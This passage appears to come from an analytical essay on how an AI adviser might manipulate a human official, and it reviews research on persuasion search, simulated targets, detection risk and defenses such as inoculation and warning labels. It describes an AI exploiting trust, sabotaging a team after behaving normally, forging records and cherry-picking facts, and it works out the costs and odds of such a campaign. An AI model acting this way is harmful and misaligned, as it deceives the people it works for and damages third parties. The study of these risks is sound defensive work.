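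Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are much larger than the others, so the AI's lead over human persuaders is the most secure finding here. None of the four experiments compared a mixed appeal with a consistent one, so we don't know from them whether mixing levers backfires. The older advice that the number of arguments alone impresses people who care little about an issue is less secure than its fame suggests, because it rests on a 1984 experiment with students. In that experiment, students whom a proposed policy would affect found nine arguments more convincing than three only when the arguments were strong. According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have hardly ever repeated the experiment. A project to repeat it began in June 2026.

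### One alarm for every lever

Together, the experiments suggest that good arguments of one kind add up, with diminishing returns, and that weak ones dilute the case. An appeal that mixes motives or goes on longer than the setting warrants can do worse, by raising doubt about the adviser's motives that makes everything in the message less persuasive. For the adviser, this doubt is a common-cause failure, since it can disable all the levers at once.

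Suppose each lever has a 2% chance of working, a 5% chance of setting off the alarm and a 93% chance of doing neither, as in the earlier example of exposure, and that one alarm cancels all the levers the adviser pulls at once. The chance that at least one of n levers works and none sets off the alarm is then 0.95ⁿ − 0.93ⁿ.

| Number of levers | No alarm exists | One at a time, until success or alarm | All at once, with a shared alarm |
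|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% | 5% |

An adviser who pulls several levers at once does best with about 16, and pulling all 50 is less effective than pulling five. If the decision is irreversible, pulling them one at a time works better, because one lever can succeed before another gives the adviser away. These figures depend on the assumption that the alarm is all or nothing. The fourth claim about the cereal made attitudes only somewhat less favorable, although the mixed appeal for the children's charity did no better than giving no reason at all.

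The sensible plan for the adviser is therefore to make one well-supported accusation and leave out the flattery and the weaker complaints. The adviser can still use several kinds of lever if they come from different people, as in Rushing's story of the politician. None of those sources argues too much or mixes motives, so each may seem reasonable on its own. This works only while the politician believes the sources are unconnected. Tracing two of them to the same AI would give the politician reason to doubt the rest.

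## How cheaply an attacker can search for a lever that works

An adviser who plans to make one well-supported accusation still has to choose which one. It could concern money, a secret meeting or a leaked document, and its evidence and wording could also vary. The fourth premise of the weakest-link argument is that an attacker can keep trying such variants with little effort or risk. Whether that is true depends largely on where the attacker tries them.

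The adviser can test a variant on the official, on other people, or on a model of the official. Testing on the official gives the most relevant result, but it is slow, and a clumsy attempt may put the official on guard. At one accusation a week, 50 attempts take about a year. Testing on strangers costs money, but they have no reason to warn the official. The adviser can also try a vast number of accusations on a language model instructed to react as the official would, starting each test with no record of the earlier ones.

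An adviser who wants to manipulate the official can first test tactics on strangers or in simulations, then use only the most successful one on the official. Even if every failed attempt would make a target more suspicious, the official never sees these failures. The weakest-link argument therefore depends less on what the adviser can try on the official than on how much the adviser can learn from strangers and simulations.

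### What the best of many variants gains

Suppose the strengths of the variants, meaning how many points each would move the official, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ. If the adviser can measure strengths exactly and picks the best of N variants, its expected strength is

μ + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected largest of N random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N).

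Real measurements contain noise, so the variant with the highest score is partly the best and partly the luckiest. If the noise is also normal, with standard deviation s, the expected gain over an average variant is

σ × m(N) × σ / √(σ² + s²)

When the noise is as large as the true spread, the last factor is 1/√2, and the gain falls by about 30%.

The result is very different if strengths have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. For example, in a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that a variant is more than x times as strong as the weakest one is 1/x². Generating 100 times as many variants then makes the strongest one ten times as strong.

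| Variants tested | Gain on a bell curve, in standard deviations | The same with noise as large as the spread | Typical best in a Pareto distribution, as a multiple of the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 |

If the variants' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of a million is about five points stronger than the average, and the best of the first hundred already provides half of that gain. Suppose the official has to move 60 points before dismissing the colleague, and an ordinary accusation moves the official by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 due to mood and circumstances. That accusation reaches the threshold 2.3% of the time, and one that is five points stronger reaches it 3.6% of the time.

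With the heavy tail, if the weakest variant moved the official by a tenth of a point, the best of 10,000 would typically move him by 12 points and the best of a million by 120. The scale has only 100 points, so any real tail must end somewhere, but it might not end before the adviser has found a variant strong enough for his purpose. An accusation 40 points stronger than the ordinary one would succeed about a third of the time.

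Comparing manipulation to password guessing assumes that the persuasiveness of arguments has an extremely heavy tail. So does the idea that an attacker could convert someone to a strange creed by trying enough arguments. If persuasiveness is distributed more like a bell curve, a brute-force search will mostly find slightly better versions of ordinary arguments.

### What it costs to test on strangers

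American campaigns routinely test advertisements on survey respondents before paying to show them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 videos by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 people. Each person watched either a campaign video or an unrelated public service announcement, then answered questions about the candidates. The data included every experiment of this kind that one testing company had run, so the campaigns couldn't hide their failures.

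They separated the true differences between advertisements from the noise. The 2018 spread in the table includes a small correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

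An advertisement one standard deviation above the average is therefore about 50% more persuasive than an average one. That difference matters in a close election but is small in absolute terms. If the presidential advertisements followed a bell curve, the best of a million would beat the average by less than two points. But the study estimated the spread and not the shape of the tail, and 617 videos are too few to reveal a one-in-a-million advertisement.

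An advertisement's features did not reliably predict how well it worked, so an attacker who wants the best variant has to find it by testing. Research assistants rated the videos on features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. In 39 checks of whether a feature predicted success across different elections, only one gave a consistent result. Pushier advertisements did more for a candidate's favorability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for vote choice.

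The search can be worth the money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce each advertisement and $2.50 per test participant, and that wins one vote for every $200 it spends on untested advertising. The campaign wins the most votes when it spends 10% to 13% of its media budget on tests. With a budget of $1 million, testing adds about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 it would win without testing. With $5 million, testing adds about 15,200 votes to the 25,000 it would otherwise win.

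AI makes written variants almost free to produce, but testing them on people still costs money. If the strength of accusations has a standard deviation of one point, and people's answers vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test on n people has noise of 20/√n. Reducing that noise to the size of the true spread takes 400 people per variant, or $1,000 at the campaigns' price. Testing a hundred variants this way costs $100,000 and gains the adviser 1.8 points, while testing a million costs $1 billion and gains 3.4.

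Testing more variants on the same number of people can make the result worse. If the adviser spread those first 40,000 people over 1,000 variants instead of 100, the noise would be more than three times the true spread and the gain would fall to about one point. Dropping weak variants early would save money, but showing each of a million variants to just one person would still cost $2.5 million.

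Real advertisers face the same noise. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) covers 819 experiments that 174 organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram. After a correction for the number of tests, only 27 of the experiments showed a clear effect. Most of the other organizations would have learned little about whether their advertisement worked, let alone whether a different one would have worked better.

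A survey test helps an attacker choose a message only if the message that does best in the survey also does best outside it. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in surveys were about 100 times as large as effects in the field. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites a review of field experiments that found no detectable average effect of campaign contact and advertising on vote choice. If every effect shrinks by the same factor, the best advertisement in the survey is still the best on television. Campaigns rely on that assumption, but Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of it. The adviser already has the official's attention, so he should lose less of the effect than a television campaign does, but he can't be sure that strangers would rank the accusations as the official would.

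### Choosing replies during a conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a search of this kind into AI persuaders. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change a person's mind. Before each message, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

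With open models, selecting replies with a reward model raised the average effect by 2.3 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. With the leading commercial models of the time, selection added only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which would leave less variation to select from. That fits the formula, in which the gain is proportional to the spread.

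The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a longer search might have achieved. If the replies' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model's predictions stayed as accurate, choosing from 100 drafts instead of 12 would raise the gain for open models from 2.3 points to 3.6, and choosing from a million would raise it to about 7. But the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing among different strategies would do better.

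The replies the search chose for open models added about one checkable claim per conversation and slightly lowered the share of claims that were accurate. The search didn't find an exotic weakness in human minds. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no reliable gain. One possible reason is that many of those conversations had succeeded because of who was being persuaded.

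Differences between strategies were also modest. The best of eight sets of instructions, which told the model to provide information, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a trial with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that an AI with a simple instruction to manipulate could sway people as effectively as one equipped with established psychological tactics.

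Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a persuader combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate is 26.5 points. If the official reacted like the average person who initially disagreed, his or her belief in the colleague's disloyalty would rise from 20 to about 46. That could be enough to exclude the colleague from a meeting, but not for a dismissal that requires 80.

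These figures are averages over many people. The official may respond unusually strongly to one accusation because of some past betrayal, and tests on strangers wouldn't reveal that. Suppose the accusations differ by one point in their general strength and by three points in how well they suit this official. Out of a million accusations, the one that works best on people in general would gain about 5 points. An attacker with a perfect model of the official could find one that gains about 15.

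So far, knowing more about a person has helped much less than that. The 2025 experiments tested three methods: giving the persuader a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, training persuaders on personal data, and training the reward model to use the same information plus nine facts such as age and party. The third comes close to testing whether a machine can predict what will work on one individual. Taken together, the methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one. An assistant that had read the official's mail for years would know far more than these persuaders did, so the result is better evidence about a stranger with a profile than about such an assistant.

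### Training against a model of the target

Researchers were training machines to manipulate simulated people before today's chatbots existed. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) set out to train an AI to steer people's choices in simple games. Training it on real people would have taken too long and required too many participants, so they used records of ordinary games to train one neural network to imitate human players, then trained a second network, the adversary, to manipulate the first.

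In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could decide when, and its goal was to make people prefer one particular square. It learned to place rewards behind the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that square. The researchers compared 162 versions of the adversary, each in 2,000 simulated games, before using the best one on 157 people.

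Those people chose the intended square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated players and the 50% expected if the adversary had no effect. So about three quarters of the adversary's advantage in the simulation carried over to people.

The quality of the model mattered a great deal. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, got only 58.1% against the network that imitated humans, because it had become skilled at manipulating a system that works differently.

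In another game, the adversary could profit by exploiting trust. A person could invest money with it, the investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers gave it only one goal, to earn as much as possible over ten rounds. It made generous repayments at first and then cut them sharply, much as an adviser might give good advice to earn the colleague's trust before exploiting it.

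*Learning to Lie* (2025) extended this from single players to groups. Twenty-five teams worked with an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to damage the team's decisions for the next fifteen. One version planned its attack using a psychological theory of how people behave, and the other used a model learned from data. Both pushed the teams' scores below those projected from the first ten rounds, and the version with the learned model did more damage.

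An attack developed against a model can also work on people, even if nobody built the model to imitate them. Google DeepMind (2024) describes tiny changes to pictures that made a vision system mistake a vase for a cat or a truck. When people had to say which of two altered pictures of a vase looked more like a cat, they tended to pick the one altered to look like a cat to the system, although they felt they were guessing. The changes biased people's choices only slightly, while the system was confidently wrong.

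The adversaries in these attacks controlled rewards, images or recommendations and didn't have to win an argument, and the players had little at stake. The attacks therefore resemble an assistant deciding what the official reads each morning more than a persuader who has to answer objections.

Language models can now simulate the conversation as well. Jones and Bergen's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes several cheap sources of feedback for training a persuader, including simulated focus groups and language models that judge how persuasive a text is. It cites research in which such judgments correlated fairly well with those of humans.

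In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade simulated people on matters such as health care, money and problems at work. Each simulated person was a language model with a hidden profile. The profiles described people who had firm beliefs, saw the issue as part of their identity, disliked pressure, or were torn. The persuader had to work out which kind of person it was dealing with.

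After each exchange, the researchers measured how likely the simulated person was to answer yes to three questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. They asked the questions in a separate copy of the conversation so they wouldn't affect the next reply. The persuader earned a reward for raising these probabilities and a larger one for winning agreement at the end.

On 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full agreement 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained mainly on final outcomes and 25.8% for the best ordinary model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Training took about 3,800 simulated conversations. The persuader learned to open with questions about the other side's concerns, then move on to detailed plans and ask for a commitment.

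Its success depended on which model played the target. On a smaller set of 60 scenarios, it won full agreement in 52% against the model it had trained on, 75% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 45% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Its skill therefore wasn't limited to the model it had trained on. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on people and leave open whether the skill would transfer to them.

How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on the test it replaces. If its scores correlate at r with the variants' true strengths on the official, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain is r × σ × m(N). Simulated tests of a million variants, with a correlation of only 0.36, then give as much expected gain as the $100,000 test of 100 variants on strangers. So even a crude simulation can be useful to an attacker, who can also use it to choose a short list of variants to test on people.

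### Why a persuasive set of facts can be hard to find

An adviser doesn't have to lie to turn the official against the colleague. The official's files may contain hundreds of true facts about the colleague, and some selection of them might look damning. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how hard it is to find such a selection.

In this model, the target has a probability in mind for each possible situation. Whenever the attacker reports a fact, the target rules out the situations that conflict with it and keeps the relative odds of the others. The attacker wants a selection of facts for which

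(probability of the remaining situations in which the claim is true) / (probability of all the remaining situations) ≥ p

where p is the success threshold. Fifty facts allow about a quadrillion selections. They can't simply be scored one by one, because each fact can change what another one means. Late nights at the office suggest dedication until the official hears that documents disappeared on the same nights.

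Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but a method that always found a successful selection quickly, whenever one exists, would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved.

The usual way to prove such a theorem is to translate a problem already known to be NP-complete into the new one. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether one can choose from a collection of groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. The printed translation has a gap, because no fact in it counts against the claim and the attacker can therefore report all of them. For example, the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} contain no exact cover, yet the corresponding facts make the target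 certain of the claim.

The theorem is still true, because set cover, a related NP-complete problem, can replace exact cover. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k of the groups together include every item. Let each item be an innocent explanation of the colleague's conduct, and let each group be the explanations that one fact rules out. Each fact also rules out a different version of the guilty story. There is also a small chance of pure coincidence, which no fact can rule out.

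If the innocent explanations are likely enough at the outset, the official will remain unconvinced unless the adviser rules out all of them except coincidence. But every fact the adviser uses also weakens the guilty story, so with a suitable threshold the adviser can use at most k facts. Choosing k facts that together rule out all the other innocent explanations is exactly the set cover problem.

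This helps explain how people can be persuaded by information they already had. The official may have had all the facts on file for years without noticing that a particular selection of them makes the colleague look guilty. Once the adviser presents that selection, the official can see its force in a moment.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical search is hard. With ten facts, the attacker can try all 1,024 selections. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy when each fact is a separate measurement of the same thing, because the attacker can report only the favorable ones. Where the search is hard, extra computing power helps little. An attacker who tries every selection needs a computer about a thousand times faster to handle ten more facts in the same time.

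The model also leaves out most of the official's layers of defense. Its target never asks why the adviser chose these facts, or what the colleague would say about them. Its attacker also can't invent facts, whereas the adviser could forge an expense record that rules out the last innocent explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the official is safe or that the adviser can find a winning selection of facts.

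### What an attacker cannot easily find out

All of these searches need a score for each attempt, which is hard to get in ordinary life. People in experiments report their opinions on a scale before and after an attempt, but the official does not, and may nod politely at an accusation while deciding to look into the adviser's motives.

An attacker can watch for signs of agreement instead, but a search that rewards those signs may produce little besides them. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their persuader only for making simulated people feel more open, it won full agreement 19% of the time, compared with 24% when they rewarded it only for the final decision. They could also read the simulated people's reactions directly, which the adviser cannot do with the official.

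An attacker who needs a lasting effect may also have to test more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If some arguments fade faster than others, the most persuasive one at first may not be the most persuasive after a month. Hewitt and colleagues raise the same possibility for advertisements and note that there is little evidence about it. An adviser who needs the official to stay convinced until a hearing next month would have to wait a month for each result, which allows about twelve rounds of testing a year.

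A simulation gives immediate results, but a search tends to push it into situations where those results are least reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues note that their model of human players learned from ordinary games, while the adversary could lead it into positions that ordinary players never reach. Similarly, if a simulated official is trained on years of routine email, the training data doesn't show how the real official reacts to a forged dossier.

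Larger searches make this worse if the simulation occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose the true strengths of accusations follow a bell curve, while the simulation's errors have a heavy tail. The top-scoring accusation out of a hundred may well be a good one, but the top scorer out of a million is almost certainly one that the simulation has badly misjudged, and it is likely to be no stronger than average against the real official. The adviser could guard against this by trying the leading candidates on people who resemble the official, but each test would again cost money and take time.

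## When a failed attempt makes the target harder to persuade

The adviser can experiment on strangers and simulations first, but eventually has to try the chosen accusation on the official, and it may fail. The fifth premise of the weakest-link argument is that such a failure leaves the official no harder to persuade than before. If each failure instead makes the official even slightly harder to persuade, that makes a large difference to a patient attacker.

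Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. When an attempt fails, the official recognizes it as manipulation with probability d and ends all contact. Each attempt therefore ends the campaign in success with probability s and in detection with probability (1 − s)d. If neither happens, the adviser tries again from the same position as before. The chance of ever succeeding is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

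If s is 2% and d is 10%, the adviser's chance of ever succeeding is about 17%, whether they plan a hundred attempts or a million. If d is zero, enough attempts make success almost certain. This resembles the intruder's dilemma, except that only a failed attempt can expose the adviser.

| Chance that the official notices a failed attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts | Success with no limit on attempts |
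|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 52% | 67% |
| 5% | 15% | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 25% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A 1% risk of detection per attempt hardly affects a campaign of ten attempts, but it cuts the chance of success by a third if the campaign continues indefinitely.

When both probabilities are small, the odds of eventual success are roughly s to d, so the adviser should choose levers by that ratio rather than by s alone. Suppose a forged record works 10% of the time and exposes the adviser in 30% of its failures, while a passing hint works 1% of the time and exposes the adviser in 1% of its failures. An adviser who relies on forgeries eventually succeeds 27% of the time, while one who relies on hints succeeds about half the time, though it may take a hundred hints.

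A failed attempt can also make the target harder to persuade without ending contact. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8% and so on, the total chance of success over an unlimited campaign is about 18%, close to the figure for a 10% risk of detection. If each failure cuts the chance by half, the total is 4%, and if it cuts the chance by only a hundredth, the total is 87%. If resistance grows more and more slowly, so that the second attempt has half the first one's chance, the third has a third of it, and so on, success is still certain eventually in theory, but the adviser would need hundreds of trillions of attempts to reach even odds.

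### How an official comes to suspect the adviser

Persuasion knowledge is the best-studied reason why a failed attempt might hurt the adviser's later chances. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea in 1994. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes it as people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Friestad and Wright argued that a remark changes its meaning once the listener recognizes it as a tactic. The official may at first hear "only someone as perceptive as you would have noticed" as a compliment. Once the official recognizes it as preparation for a request, the next compliment will sound different too, and perhaps so will the urgent warning after it. A single failure can therefore weaken tactics that the adviser has not yet tried.

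Recognizing a manipulation tactic takes some attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that flattery made shoppers suspicious of a salesperson when the motive was easy to see and the shoppers had the mental capacity to think about it. People who recognize a tactic also don't necessarily resist it. For example, someone who knows why a shop is holding a sale may still want a coat that is on sale there.

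A second reason is reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that somebody is threatening their freedom to choose want to restore it, and they can do so by rejecting the message. Later researchers have usually measured reactance as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. It doesn't require suspicion of dishonesty. An honest adviser can provoke it by saying that the official has no choice but to dismiss the colleague today, so a lever such as urgency may create resistance even when the reason for it is real.

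Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, explains why the official may notice nothing. People presume honesty until something triggers doubt. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, strange behavior, a story that is inconsistent or conflicts with known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Even then, the listener is only suspicious and needs more evidence before concluding that the speaker is lying. If none turns up, the suspicion tends to lapse.

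An attempt can therefore fail without alerting the official. An official who finds the forged records unconvincing may think the adviser was careless. Similarly, the students whom an AI had misled four times rated error and deception about equally likely. People are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. Across hundreds of experiments, they have been right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Levine's account, d depends mostly on whether the official has facts to compare with the accusation, or a friend who points out that the adviser wants the colleague's job.

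### What resisting does to a belief

An official who rejects the accusation may become more certain of the belief it challenged. The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty studied this effect in 2002 by having students argue against a proposal for new compulsory exams. Students who resisted became more certain of their original view, but only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the arguments they had faced were strong. This greater certainty made their attitudes more resistant to further attack and a better predictor of what they intended to do.

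Tormala and Petty think people who resist an argument infer that they must be right, because it couldn't change their minds. Their later experiments fit this explanation. Resisting a message made people more certain of their views when the message came from an expert but not when it came from someone with little expertise, and this happened mainly among people who had thought hard about the message.

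This means that the adviser's most convincing attempts backfire the most when they fail. An official who spends an evening on a convincing dossier from a trusted AI and finds the flaw in it should end up more confident in the colleague than before, while one who dismisses a weak rumor between meetings probably won't. An adviser who is bound to fail might therefore prefer to fail with something trivial.

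However, more certainty can sometimes mean less resistance. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. In its three experiments, certainty made one-sided attitudes harder to change but mixed ones easier. If the official has always thought the colleague gifted but slightly untrustworthy, becoming more certain of that opinion could leave the official more open to the next accusation.

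Some people move away from a persuader's position. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, asked Americans what they thought of a rule requiring parties to nominate women in at least 30% of contested congressional races. Each person then read a senator's argument for the opposite view and answered again. Of the 490 people whose change they measured, 46% did not move, 38% moved toward the senator's position and 16% moved further away from it. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the people who moved in either direction may simply have picked a neighboring number the second time.

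Valli and Nai also asked about eight ways of resisting, including arguing back, doubting the senator's competence, getting angry and thinking of others who agreed. Considered separately, only arguing back and regarding the message as manipulative were associated with less persuasion. Anger alone made no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that reactance is the main danger to a pushy adviser. All eight combined were a much stronger predictor. Valli and Nai estimate that people who resisted least moved 2.7 points toward the senator on an 11-point scale, while those who resisted most moved 0.9 points away.

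This resembles the total-effort case more than a series of layers that can each stop an attack. But the data are correlational, and people whose opinion hadn't changed may have inferred afterwards that they had resisted.

### How far distrust spreads

If the official catches the adviser in a lie, the adviser could send someone else. Whether this works depends on whether the official now distrusts only the adviser or everyone who brings such news.

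According to Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, the marketing researchers Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie found that people exposed to a deceptive advertisement responded less favorably to later ones, both from the same advertiser and from others that had done nothing wrong. The effect was still present 24 hours later. Darke and Ritchie argue that the deception made people think worse of advertising in general. In *Great expectations and broken promises* (2010), Darke, Ashworth and Main report that misleading claims and product failures can also make people distrust unrelated products and companies.

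Darke had found something similar with 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. Sales clerks flattered some customers before the purchase and some after it, and only chatted with the rest. According to Ray, customers reacted badly to flattery even when the clerk had already made the sale and had no obvious reason to flatter them. They seem to have distrusted salespeople before they reached the kiosk.

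This is a risk for an attacker who uses many voices. If the think tank report in Rushing's story turned out to be fabricated, the politician might also doubt the chief of staff and the constituents, even without tracing them to the same AI. In the formula, d would then stand for losing the whole campaign instead of one voice.

But an advertiser is usually a stranger, and most people readily think badly of advertising. The official knows the chief of staff personally and may have twenty years of evidence of their honesty. Doubt about a forged think tank report is more likely to spread to other think tanks than to an old friend, so the adviser's best option is to pass the next accusation through someone the official doesn't associate with the first.

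How strongly people react once they recognize persuasion also varies a great deal. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), notes that most research has found that persuasion knowledge increases resistance and lowers people's opinion of what marketers do, but that results differ considerably between studies. A single value of d for every official and every lever would describe this evidence poorly.

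### Weak attacks as practice

If resisting one attempt prepares people for the next, someone who wants to protect the official could arrange a harmless attempt in advance. William McGuire, whose list of steps in persuasion appeared earlier, proposed this in the early 1960s and called it inoculation, comparing it to a vaccine made from a weakened virus.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Without any attack, students' agreement averaged about 13 on a 15-point scale. An essay attacking the belief brought the average below 7. Students who had first read weaker objections, with answers to them, averaged above 10 after the attack. Those who had read only arguments for the belief scored barely higher than students with no preparation.

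The official's trust in the colleague may be a belief of this kind, since nobody has attacked it. A friend could say, "Someone may show you expense claims that look padded. The department pays those costs in advance, so the totals always look too high." The official would then have an answer to the records and know that somebody might try to use them.

That second effect matters in inoculation theory, which holds that people start preparing a defense only when they realize their belief is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes this sense of threat as something like a threshold. People need enough of it to start building defenses, but research has not found that more threat reliably produces more resistance. Frightening the official about manipulation would therefore be no better than a plain warning.

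An incompetent attacker may inoculate the target by accident. An official who spots a crude forgery learns that somebody is targeting the colleague and gets practice in checking records. The official can gain this warning and some useful answers without becoming any surer of the colleague, so the effect need not conflict with Tormala and Petty's finding that weak attacks leave certainty unchanged.

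Trials generally find that inoculation helps, at least when people are tested soon afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average benefit of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes a study in which inoculation fully protected people against misinformation about climate change that they encountered a week later.

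Those trials mostly prepared people for a particular claim. More recent programs try to teach the techniques behind many claims, which would suit an official who doesn't know what the adviser will say. The best known is *Bad News*, an online game in which players build a following by spreading false stories. They learn six techniques, including impersonating people, attacking opponents and stirring up emotion. More than a million people have played the game. *Good News about Bad News* reports a randomized trial in which the game had an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how reliable players thought misleading headlines were.

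However, recognizing a technique is easier in a test than in a social media feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people identify techniques when a researcher asks them to look, but found that it had limited effect in a feed. Like someone scrolling a feed, the official receives the morning briefing without being told to look for manipulation.

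### Labels and warnings

An official could also get a warning at the moment of the attempt. Researchers have studied this kind of warning extensively using labels on sponsored content, such as a note that a company paid for a blog post. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers.

| What the label affected | Correlation with having a label |
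|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it was meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resistance | 0.11 |
| Credibility | −0.13 |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 (no reliable effect) |

The labels helped people recognize what they were reading much more than they made people resist it. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people. Eisend and colleagues also found that recognizing an advertisement mainly helped people remember the brand, while understanding its purpose lowered their opinion of it.

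This may explain why labeling a message as AI-written achieves so little, since readers learn what wrote the message but not why it was written. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved people by almost 10 points on average. The labels made no detectable difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it. This matches Chen and colleagues' result for immigration, while in Tomaino's studies the label weakened resistance. An official who already knows that the assistant is an AI would learn nothing from the label.

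Smith and colleagues tried a far more specific warning. They gave 488 people in the United States a chatbot that pretended to offer advice while pursuing a harmful hidden goal. It might, for example, push risky decisions on someone who asked about managing money. Participants picked one of the topics on which they believed the harmful view least and were least confident in their answer. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

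For about half of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply. It displayed a message that the chatbot could be manipulative and tagged the earlier replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply. Participants could open a tag to see the relevant words highlighted, an explanation of how the tactic might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it might serve.

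People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, and people with them moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. On a seven-point scale, the warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5. They lowered ratings of its ethics more than ratings of its competence, so people seem to have concluded that a capable adviser was working against them. By the formula, warnings that raised d from 1% to 25% would cut the adviser's chance of ever succeeding from 67% to 8%.

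People who received the warnings resisted mostly without confrontation. Across the whole conversation, including the first few messages, sent before any warning appeared, 40% of their messages contained no pushback, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, and fewer than 5% confronted it about its motives. An attacker who watched only for open accusations of manipulation would have missed most of the damage. But participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show how many would have ended contact, as the formula assumes they would.

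The warnings also had the advantage that DISARM could read the chatbot's tactic and goal from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. Nobody protecting the official could count on that, because a real attacker would not supply the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either.

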